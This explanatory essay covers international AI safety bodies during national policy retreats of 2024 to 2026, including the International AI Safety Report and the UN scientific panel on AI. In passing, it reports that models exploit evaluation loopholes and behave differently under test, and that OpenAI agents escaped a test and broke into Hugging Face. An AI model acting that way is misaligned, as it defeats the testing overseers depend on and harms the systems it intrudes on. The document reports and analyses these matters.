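# International AI safety bodies during the national retreats of 2024 to 2026

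## The national retreats, and how to tell whether an international body offsets them

International AI safety bodies are the organisations, meetings and reporting schemes through which governments jointly study and manage the risks of advanced AI. Most date from 2023 or later. In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted a summit at Bletchley Park on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, such as large language models. The summit led to a scientific review, the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), and a series of further summits. Also in 2023, the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. In 2024 the member states of the United Nations decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments to discuss it. The United Kingdom, the United States and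 several other countries also founded safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

From January 2025, some of these governments began to loosen or drop what they had put in place. A national retreat here means that a government repeals, delays or weakens an AI safety rule or institution, or withdraws from an international commitment on AI. The European Union counts as a government because its laws bind companies directly. The international bodies mostly carried on, and new ones opened. It is harder to say whether they offset any of the retreats, and the answer depends first on what the governments undid.

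### Six retreats, January 2025 to July 2026

The earliest retreat was in the United States, where Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 had imposed reporting duties on companies building the most capable models. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to enforce these duties under the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defence. Companies had to tell the federal government about their current and planned training runs, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they protected them. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to elicit harmful behaviour from a model. Until the department set its own thresholds, the duties covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone who acquired or owned a very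 large computing cluster had to report its location and total power.

Donald Trump revoked the 2023 AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it 59th among 78 presidential actions to be repealed. The reasons given at the start of the document concern diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, not AI. Trump gave a reason three days later in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to identify any agency actions taken under the 2023 order that stood in the way of this policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them.

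France hosted the third AI summit, in Paris, on 10 and 11 February 2025. The closing statement has 60 signatories: 58 states, including China and India, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The United States did not sign, and neither did the United Kingdom, which had started the summit series. The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to the planned UN panel and UN dialogue, so the two absences were an early sign of how much support those bodies were likely to get.

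The two governments seem to have refused for opposite reasons, as the Law Gazette observed at the time. The British thought the text too weak. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question, Vallance (2025) said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not go far enough into the harder questions of national security. Twycross (2025), another minister, repeated this in a letter that July and added that the UK had signed the summit's separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. The British complaint has some merit, since the statement's paragraph on trust and safety is three sentences long and the only risk it singles out is the one to "information integrity". Washington gave no reasons, but Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" and had come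 to talk about opportunity. Strictly speaking, a government that declines to sign a new text is not withdrawing from any existing commitment. The American refusal still fits the definition of a retreat because of the policy around it, but the British one fits it poorly.

Three days after the summit closed, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee in a letter that the institute would address chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and that other parts of his department would handle bias and freedom of speech. He gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse and told it to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country.

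In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and announced that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). The centre stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. A notice of 10 June from NIST (2025) describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. It also took on the task of arguing against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In late September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). That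 is probably why the office now appears on its website as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its remit still includes opposing foreign regulation, alongside the aim of US "dominance" in international standards.

The fourth retreat was a declaration to the UN Security Council. On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to bring AI under centralised control and global governance. The General Assembly had set up the UN panel and dialogue four weeks earlier. The United States later voted against the panel, and it did not back the 2026 edition of the Safety Report.

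On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering the United States out of 66 international organisations, 31 of them in the UN system. The list included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which writes the standard scientific assessments of global warming, but not the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy states that collects company reports under the G7 code. The withdrawals therefore affected AI cooperation indirectly, by showing that the United States would leave a scientific body as readily as a political one. Anyone planning the budget or membership of an AI panel had to take that into account.

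The EU retreated by delaying part of its AI Act. The Act, adopted in 2024, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to sort job applicants, and most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them by 16 months. The main date is now December 2027. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. The Act's transparency rules still took effect on 2 August, and its separate duties for general-purpose AI, which had applied since August 2025, stayed in place. The postponement therefore affects recruitment software and credit scoring more than the frontier models that most of the international bodies worry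 about.

Observers dispute some of these cases, especially the institutes. Kyle insisted that the British institute's work "won't change", but technology experts saw a pivot from safety to national security (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). In his written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better matched priorities the team had "always focused on". Carvao (2025) wrote that the American change marked a turn from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a notice from a US advocacy group, MacKenzie welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

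The evidence suggests that the American institute has continued its testing work. NIST's recruitment page, *Careers at CAISSI*, describes voluntary evaluations of leading companies' most capable models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that in May 2026 the institute announced agreements of this kind with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Its role abroad did change. In 2024 the Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes. A year later the American institute, a member of that network, had instructions to resist other countries' rules. That change matters more than the institute's new name when assessing what international bodies can offset.

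US policy also changed direction during the period. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on frontier models, under which developers take part voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likens some of the order's tasks to those in the repealed 2023 order.

### Four kinds of international body

The bodies that stayed in place through all this do quite different jobs, and a retreat hurts them in different ways.

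Some bodies assess science. The Safety Report does this, as does the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel), whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Both present evidence and leave policy recommendations to others. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN panel's co-chairs chose this approach because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. Such a body has an effect only when a legislator, official or engineer acts on its evidence. It can work without every government's consent, as long as someone pays the staff and experts are willing to write.

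Others convene governments. These include the AI summits and the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), which first met in Geneva in July 2026. They mostly produce statements, whose force depends on who endorses them, so a government's absence weakens a summit more than it weakens a scientific panel.

In February 2025 the OECD launched the Hiroshima framework, a questionnaire through which organisations publicly describe how they follow the G7's code of conduct, known as the Hiroshima code. Publication lets customers, journalists and regulators compare developers' answers, and a company may find it awkward to drop a practice it has described in public. The day-to-day running of such a scheme depends more on companies than on governments. But many frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, are American, and their willingness to complete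 the questionnaire may depend partly on the US government's view of it.

The network of safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, works on testing. The American institute's list of its own work, kept by NIST, includes a set of evaluation practices from the network and joint tests with the British institute. The network is the most exposed to a retreat because its members are national bodies, and a government that changes its institute's remit also changes part of the network.

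None of these bodies can compel a state or a company to do anything. The UN panel and the Dialogue cannot make rules, the Hiroshima code is voluntary, and the American institute tests models by agreement with their developers. By contrast, section 4.2 of the 2023 order required companies above the threshold to give the government their red-team results. An international body that wants the same information has to ask for it or persuade a government to require it.

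### What offsetting means, and five tests for it

An international body offsets a national retreat if safety policy or company conduct ends up stricter than it would have been had the retreat happened and the body not existed. The body doesn't have to restore everything the retreat removed, so an offset can be partial, and partial offsets are the most likely kind. Suppose a developer no longer has to send its red-team results to the US government, but publishes a summary of them because the Hiroshima questionnaire includes questions about testing. The government has lost the detail and the legal right to it, but the public has gained information it would not otherwise have had, so this is a small offset. If the developer would have published the same summary anyway, in the document it releases with each new model, there is no offset.

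Five tests help to sort the cases. They run roughly from the easiest to answer to the hardest.

1. Did the body continue to meet, publish or test after the retreat?
2. Did the retreating states still take part, and at what level? At the first Dialogue, for instance, the United States spoke through a senior adviser from the White House science office, which is participation, though of a modest sort.
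3. Did the body's money and staff come from sources that the retreating states do not control? If they did not, one government's budget decision could close it.
4. Did its content stay undiluted? Authors and diplomats can soften a text to keep a reluctant government on board, or leave out a subject because they expect trouble over it.
5. Did the body change a decision, by a government or a company, that would otherwise have gone differently?

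An international body can gain broad participation at the expense of strong content. The Paris statement drew 60 signatories, including China, but its passage on safety was thin, and Britain gave this kind of weakness as its reason for not signing. A stronger text might have won Britain's signature and lost others. A high number of signatories is therefore poor evidence of strong content, and a missing signature may even mean that the drafters refused to weaken the text.

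Only the fifth test bears directly on offsetting, and the first four matter mainly as conditions for it. It is also the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the body. Kyle's letter of February 2025 shows the difficulty. After explaining the institute's new focus on security, he cited the Safety Report, published a few weeks earlier, for its warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. He wrote that the country could not afford to ignore this. A reader could take the passage as proof that the international report helped keep loss of human control within the institute's remit when the minister narrowed it.

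But the institute had worked on that risk since 2023, before the Safety Report existed. Kyle may have kept the work because his officials advised it, and cited the report to support a choice he had already made. The institute also supplies the report's secretariat, so British officials had helped produce the document their own minister quoted. To establish whether the report influenced his decision, one would need drafts of the new remit from before the report came out, or an account from someone present of what changed and why. Outsiders seldom get either. They usually have weaker evidence, such as a citation, a sequence of dates, a clause in a law that resembles one in a report, or a comparison with a similar government that ignored the body. Several of these together can make influence probable, but a citation alone is weak evidence because politicians quote authorities for many reasons.

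The Safety Report would have passed the first test on the day it was published, even if Kyle had never read it. A body's survival is even weaker evidence that it offsets the national retreats. A government that wants to act freely has good reason to oppose a body that constrains it, but much less reason to oppose one it can safely ignore, so some bodies may last because they change nothing. A panel that published only one report before losing its funding might still have changed a law.

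## The International AI Safety Report

The Safety Report predates all of the retreats. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 30 nations agreed to support an independent international review of frontier AI's capabilities and risks. Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, told a parliamentary committee that the United Kingdom, as summit host, had commissioned the review and housed its secretariat in the AI Safety Institute. The chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award and founded Mila, a research institute in Montreal. He has since also become co-chair of the UN panel.

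### Five publications in two years

An interim report came out in May 2024, the month of the second AI summit, in Seoul. The first full edition, with contributions from about 100 experts, followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The report's writers then published two shorter Key Updates in October and November 2025, explaining in an opinion piece that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". The same line appears in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with the chair. The October update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The November update, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources posted as *Second key update* (2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition, 220 pages long, appeared in February 2026, about two weeks before the AI summit in Delhi.

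That edition seems to be the latest in the series. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a paper from November 2026, still cites it, alongside the UN panel's preliminary report of July. Neither Bengio nor the British government appears to have announced a third edition, and there is some reason to doubt that one is planned. DSIT published a procurement notice for the February 2026 edition in April 2025, so an edition for early 2027 would have needed a similar notice in the spring of 2026, and none seems to have appeared. However, procurement notices are an incomplete guide to what a government intends, and after the Delhi summit Vallance was still telling the House of Lords that the UK "is secretariat" to the report.

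### How an edition comes about

The British technology secretary appoints the report's chair directly, and in 2025 he extended Bengio's appointment by 12 months to cover the second edition. According to a DSIT procurement notice, *International Resource* (2025), the chair decides the final scope, selects the writers and senior advisers, manages the drafting, convenes the advisory panel, and promotes the report to policymakers and the press.

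DSIT then pays Mila to recruit and employ the writers, designers, proofreaders and copyeditors. It awarded this contract without competition, reasoning that the writers had to be accountable to the chair and that only the chair's own institute could create that link. The arrangement keeps civil servants out of the line of command between Bengio and his team. It also gives one scientist a lot of influence over an international assessment, because Bengio chairs the report, picks its writers and founded the organisation that receives the money.

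More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, under two lead writers: Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French computing institute. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a review in two rounds. Specialists from outside the team read early drafts first. The team then put together a full draft and sent it to a much wider group, including:

- the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are the nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations;
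- senior advisers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing;
- civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The writers considered all the comments and used those they thought appropriate. They had full discretion over the content, and the governments' nominees gave only technical feedback. Governments therefore could not veto any of the text and did not have to endorse it. According to a disclaimer at the front, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or the governments that supported it.

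Governments state their priorities in the forewords. In the 2026 edition, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, wrote about trust, adoption and prosperity. Ashwini Vaishnaw, a minister in India, which was about to host the Delhi summit, wrote about fair access to computing power and data. Keeping these priorities in signed forewords is a sensible way to give sponsors some visibility without letting them influence the chapters.

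The report also recommends no policies. This makes it easy for a government to take part, and probably helps to explain how countries as different as China, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia could nominate experts to the same panel. But a government can welcome the evidence and then do nothing about it.

### British money and British copyright

All the funding on public record comes from the United Kingdom. In August 2024 the government agreed to pay Mila £200,000 for work on the interim report and the first full edition, according to DSIT's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The contract for the second edition, which ran until 31 March 2026, was worth £720,000. DSIT also hired a translation firm for £62,820 (DSIT, 2025). These figures exclude the salaries of the British officials in the secretariat and the reviewers' time, so the true cost is higher.

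The secretariat for the 2026 edition had nine people at the British institute and five at Mila. The Crown owns the copyright, and enquiries go to a DSIT address. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) understandably called the first edition a "U.K. government report", although its contributors came from all over the world.

This is a narrow base of support for a body meant to outlast changes in national policy. The American retreat did no visible damage to the report's budget or secretariat, because neither depended on Washington, but a British retreat could end the series. A UK minister would only have to let the chair's appointment and the Mila contract lapse. No public withdrawal would be needed, because no treaty obliges the UK to continue.

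Britain has so far supported the report more than the events of February 2025 might suggest. That month the government declined to sign the Paris statement and narrowed the remit of its own institute. Two months later DSIT published its plan for the second Mila contract, which was worth more than three times as much as the first. The two contracts may not have covered the same share of the work, since DSIT signed the first one after the interim report had come out. Even so, the increase in spending suggests that the government did not want to abandon the report.

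The evidence from late 2026 is less clear. Narayan signed his foreword in February as a DSIT minister, but *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a September letter from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, addressed him at the Cabinet Office and at a new department for business, innovation, science and trade. In October the AI Security Institute's website still described it as a directorate of DSIT, so it is unclear which department is now responsible for the secretariat. Britain and Canada renewed their cooperation on AI security that month. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers exchanges of information on frontier risks, possible joint evaluations and work on technical standards. It does not mention the Safety Report, and the Canadian partner is the country's national safety institute, not Mila. The British government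 is clearly interested in frontier risks, but it could pursue that interest without paying for another edition.

If Britain stopped funding the report, some of the work would survive. The report's open licence lets anyone copy and adapt it with attribution, and the known contracts for the second edition total less than £800,000, which another government or a large foundation could afford. The expert nominations would be harder to replace. About 30 governments made them because a summit of states had asked for the report, and a private sponsor would not have that authority. Several governments could share the cost, which would protect the report if one of them changed its mind. But each could then threaten to stop paying, which might reduce the writers' freedom. The present arrangement avoids that problem only as long as Britain, the sole funder, leaves the writers alone, and there is no sign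 that it has interfered with the text.

### The American refusal to back the 2026 edition

The United States backed the first full edition, which listed the Commerce Department among its supporters. American officials commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to endorse the final version. Bengio confirmed this when the report came out in February 2026. The Commerce Department did not reply to a reporter who asked why.

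The administration may have objected to something in the text, or it may have been leaving international bodies in general. The second explanation fits with Trump's order to leave 66 organisations, signed only four weeks earlier, but it doesn't explain why American officials commented on drafts. Perhaps specialists in the government took the report seriously and their superiors overruled them late on, but nobody involved has said so publicly.

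The refusal did not lead to a wider withdrawal. UCT Libraries' *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a notice from the University of Cape Town, describes the first edition's advisory panel as representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries, without the United States, and the same three organisations. One smaller country may have replaced another, but the drop of one is what an American departure alone would produce. China, India, Japan, Brazil and all the large European economies nominated representatives.

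A common view at the time was that the refusal was largely symbolic, because the report does not depend on American support. Bengio said that the wider the consensus on AI, the better. The report seems to have lost little. The United States had no veto over it and, as far as the contracts show, paid for none of it. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology remained on the writing team, and the main American developers reviewed the draft. It is hard to identify any knowledge that the 2026 edition lacks because of the refusal.

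The argument against that view is that American officials are important readers of the report, because most frontier developers answer to American law. A government that nominates an expert has someone who has read the drafts, argued about them and can explain the findings to colleagues at home. The United States gave that up in the year its own policy on frontier models was most unsettled. Its absence also made it easier for American officials to dismiss the findings as other countries' opinions. Signing would not have committed the United States to any policy, so the refusal also suggests how little the administration wanted to be associated with this kind of work.

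Both arguments tend to depend on the earlier American support having had some value under Trump. The first edition appeared within days of his inauguration, so almost all the work on it took place under Biden, and the backing was in practice Biden's. The 2026 edition was the first that the new administration had to decide whether to back. It might have ignored the findings even if it had signed. The refusal therefore probably reduced the report's influence in Washington, but by less than a comparison of the two lists of countries would suggest.

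### A narrower scope

The first edition covered a wide range of harms. Ali mentions threats to privacy, copyright and the environment, as well as chemical and biological attacks and attempts to manipulate the public. Bengio and his team limited the second edition to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

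In his foreword, Bengio gives two reasons for narrowing the report to the frontier of AI. Careful analysis is especially valuable there because uncertainty is greatest, and a narrower report would complement other assessments, especially the UN panel's. Bengio and colleagues also cite the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 summit, which identified the frontier as where "particular safety risks arise".

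A sceptic could argue instead that the team trimmed the report to suit the British government, its host, or to keep the support of a reluctant United States. Two of the subjects that disappeared were bias and the environment, and the Trump administration was hostile to government work on diversity and climate. In February 2025 Kyle had also removed bias from the remit of the British institute, which runs most of the secretariat.

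The evidence for this is circumstantial, and some evidence counts against it. Bengio, who sets the scope as chair, has been warning about frontier risks since long before the retreats. The 2026 edition still has chapters on the labour market and human autonomy, which have little to do with the British institute's new focus on security. Privacy and copyright did not obviously irritate either government, and if the aim was to please Washington, it failed.

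The timing weakens the stated reason. The second edition was planned from February to July 2025, and the General Assembly did not set up the UN panel until that August. Governments had agreed in 2024 to create a panel, so the team could expect one, but could not know what it would cover or how good it would be. The panel's first report came out in July 2026. For the five months before that, a policymaker who wanted an international assessment of bias or environmental impact had only the Safety Report's 2025 edition to rely on.

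The narrower scope looks like an editorial choice, and there is no good evidence that it was a concession. Concentrating on the frontier lets a small team examine in more depth the risks on which governments have the least information of their own. But a narrower report can make up for fewer of the national retreats. For example, the EU's delay affects recruitment and credit-scoring software, where discrimination is one of the main worries, and the 2026 edition is of little help on that subject.

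### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues build the 2026 edition around what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues do not tell governments which mistake to prefer, but try to make the choice easier by stating what researchers know as concretely as possible and marking the gaps. Tanner and colleagues note that the UN panel made much the same point in its July report.

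The dilemma can serve as an argument for a retreat as well as against one. A government that wants to delay a rule can say that the evidence is immature and that a bad rule would be hard to undo. This argument is stronger against a ban or a design standard, which can entrench a mistake, than against a duty to report test results, which mostly produces the information that a government facing the dilemma lacks. Biden's 2023 order included such reporting duties. When Trump repealed the order, he removed one of the few legal channels through which evidence could have reached a government early.

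The Safety Report cannot replace that channel, because it only synthesises existing research. It can give a minister in Nairobi or Santiago the same summary of the public evidence as a minister in London. That is useful, particularly for governments with no testing institute of their own, but it does little to reveal evidence that companies keep to themselves.

The findings on testing make the dilemma worse, because governments that wait for test results before acting are relying on evidence that has become less trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model may therefore behave well in tests and differently in real use, and a dangerous capability may go unnoticed until after release.

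### What the writers found about safeguards

The 2026 edition's overall judgement is that methods for managing AI risks are improving but still inadequate. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a document in which a developer describes how it plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Many contain "if-then" commitments, in which the company promises specific protections if a model reaches a specified level of dangerous capability. The Office of the Chair's press release for the November Key Update, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, said that the number of companies with such frameworks had more than doubled but that the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain. The frameworks also differ in which risks they cover. Most such measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them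 into law.

Biological weapons provide the clearest case of companies acting before the evidence was conclusive. In 2025 several developers tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards. The companies treated the failure to show safety as a sufficient reason to add protection, which is one practical answer to the evidence dilemma. No general rule required this, and a competitor could have read the same results as permission to release without extra precautions.

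Since no single safeguard is reliable, the International AI Safety Report describes a layered approach. Developers test a model before release, monitor its use afterwards and track incidents, so that one measure may catch what another misses. Other layers lie outside the model. For instance, governments can make the materials for a biological weapon harder to buy, even if AI has made the weapon easier to design. The report does not say who should adopt which measure or whether the law should require it, so it stops short of recommending the approach, though a reader could easily take the description for advice.

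Bengio was blunter in his interview with Transformer, saying that capabilities were still advancing much faster than the means of managing their risks, and that this put the ball "in the hands of the policymakers". His example was a series of cyberattacks in late 2025 in which a group, allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. He said the ability of language models to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. He also complained that people pay too little attention to how companies could use AI to build monopolies, or politicians to entrench themselves in power. The report's table of contents lists no separate section on that subject.

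### How quickly the findings age

The pace that Bengio describes is a problem for the report too. In February 2026 he and his colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is at least 16 times as long as the February figure if a working day is eight hours.

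The ratio is rough because "reliably" is a stricter standard than "often", and models always manage longer tasks when the standard is looser. Even with a generous allowance for this, anyone who relied on the February figure in December would badly underestimate what agents can do. The same edition also projected that, if progress continued at its current rate, AI would be able to handle well-defined software tasks of several days by 2030. Models have come close to that level more than three years early.

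Some of the delay comes from how the team works. It began the second edition in the first half of 2025 and published it in February 2026, and a draft that has to pass through dozens of national nominees, advisers and companies cannot change every week. The team used the Key Updates to address this, but none seems to have appeared in 2026, although progress was faster still that year. After OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the quickest international assessment came from Bengio's other body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel announced its brief on the incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), dated 21 September.

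The February edition of the International AI Safety Report warned that models were learning to exploit loopholes in evaluations and that testing before release was becoming less dependable. This warning has aged better than the coding figure. The July incident, which began inside an evaluation, made it more relevant five months later. Legislators whose bills will take a year or more to pass can rely more safely on findings like this than on any measurement of what current models can do.

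## The UN scientific panel on AI

The UN panel had been working for about four months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It has a firmer legal basis than the Safety Report, which depends on one minister's appointment and one government's contracts. A General Assembly resolution created the panel, so no single state can end it by letting a contract lapse. But the panel has no budget of its own, and the United States, which let the resolution pass in August 2025, voted against the appointment of the panel's members less than six months later.

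### Eleven months of drafting

The proposal came from a temporary expert group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. Its final 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, called for a scientific panel and a global dialogue, according to the *FAQ* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In September 2024 the member states accepted both ideas in the Global Digital Compact but left the terms for later. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that followed.

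The first draft, of 19 March 2025, already asked for one annual report on the main trends in AI research. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a faster schedule, with each working group publishing a report and then an update six months later. The Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* also recommended that the experts have no direct ties to industry or government. Companies would advise through a separate council, and each working group could include up to three specialists with industry links. The final resolution contains no such restriction.

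Governments argued most about their own role, according to Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The bloc wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, and more say over nominations. Richer countries opposed any such channel. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance. Governments were also wary of the UN itself, whose agencies compete for mandates and donations, and did not want its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) to run the secretariat. They could not agree on detailed working rules, so they adopted a vague text. Oweke was a party to this dispute, but the resolution supports his account on the main point, since it gives governments no say over what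 the panel writes.

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The European Union welcomed the consensus, while Iraq, speaking for the developing countries, warned that their flexibility did not mean they had given up their priorities. The UN record shows that the United States was willing to object that morning. It demanded a recorded vote on another item, about cooperation with a grouping of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote no. It could have done the same on the AI resolution but stayed silent.

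### The terms of resolution 79/325

Paragraph 1 of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) creates a panel of 40 people who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and do no experiments. Each year they must give the Assembly one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they may add thematic briefs when they see a need. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. The co-chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year, and the panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The preamble limits the scope to non-military AI.

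Under paragraph 2, candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and those appointed must keep their disclosures up to date. It does not specify who reviews the disclosures, what happens if someone finds a conflict, or whether the public may see them. Paragraph 3 requires the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 names, giving "due consideration" to states' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. UN staff are ineligible, but people who work for companies or governments may serve.

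Paragraphs 10 and 11 cover funding. The Secretary-General must find secretariat support "within existing resources and mandates", so the panel got no new budget. States, companies, foundations and other donors may contribute voluntarily if the contributions are public. The Assembly did not require the same disclosure of members' interests, and much of the later dispute about independence concerns that difference. The Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms at a review in 2027.

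These terms protect the panel from a national retreat in one respect, because a hostile government has no budget line to cut. But if donors lose interest, the panel would have only the time that existing UN staff can spare.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. ODET, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO reviewed them. Guterres then recommended 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities. The United States, China and Germany each have two members, the most the resolution allows.

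The General Assembly can make such appointments without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for one. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only about three-fifths of the 193 member states voting yes. The United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 states recorded no vote. This does not imply opposition, since some were probably absent or indifferent, and a state that falls two years behind on its UN dues can lose its vote.

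According to the UN's summary of her speech, the American representative cited sovereignty and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, quoted the American delegate, Lovelace, as saying that Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies open to influence from authoritarian regimes. She also objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

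The argument about regulation does not fit the resolution, which gives the panel no power to make or even recommend rules. A government might reasonably fear that shared evidence will lead to rules later, but that objection applies to any scientific assessment. The complaint about selection is stronger, because the panel's FAQ lists the criteria, including expertise, geography and gender balance, but does not explain how the reviewers narrowed 2,600 names to 40.

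Several delegations regretted that there had been a vote at all. Spain's representative, also speaking for Costa Rica, answered the point about sovereignty by arguing that AI makes countries depend on each other in ways no state can govern alone. China wanted the panel to treat help for developing countries as a core issue. Governments had failed to set rules for how the panel would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and the British representative asked the members to agree on their own and publish them.

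Ukraine abstained because it had serious reservations about the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and a management role at a leading state-owned bank. It supported the panel itself and had joined the EU's statement welcoming it, but the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one nominee and support the other 39.

Nobody opposed the resolution that created the panel in August, but the February vote on its members was contested. The membership may be part of the reason. The August resolution set up the panel without naming its members, and gave it no new budget, no military remit and no power to recommend. In February the Assembly had to approve 40 people, including citizens of China, Russia and Iran, and the United States objected to the panel "as currently constituted". The main cause, though, is probably that American policy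 had hardened in between, with Kratsios's speech to the Security Council and Trump's order to leave 66 international organisations. The American speech attacked the Dialogue as well, even though the Dialogue's terms had not changed since August.

The vote did not affect the panel's existence, which the Assembly had settled in August. The members' terms run until 11 February 2029. The vote showed that the panel would lack the political support of the United States, where most frontier developers are based, although two American scientists, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve on it.

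### A report in 120 days

The panel first met on 3 March 2026, by video. Guterres told the members that the world was looking to them for clarity, according to the UN's *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. Their first report had to be ready for the Dialogue in early July.

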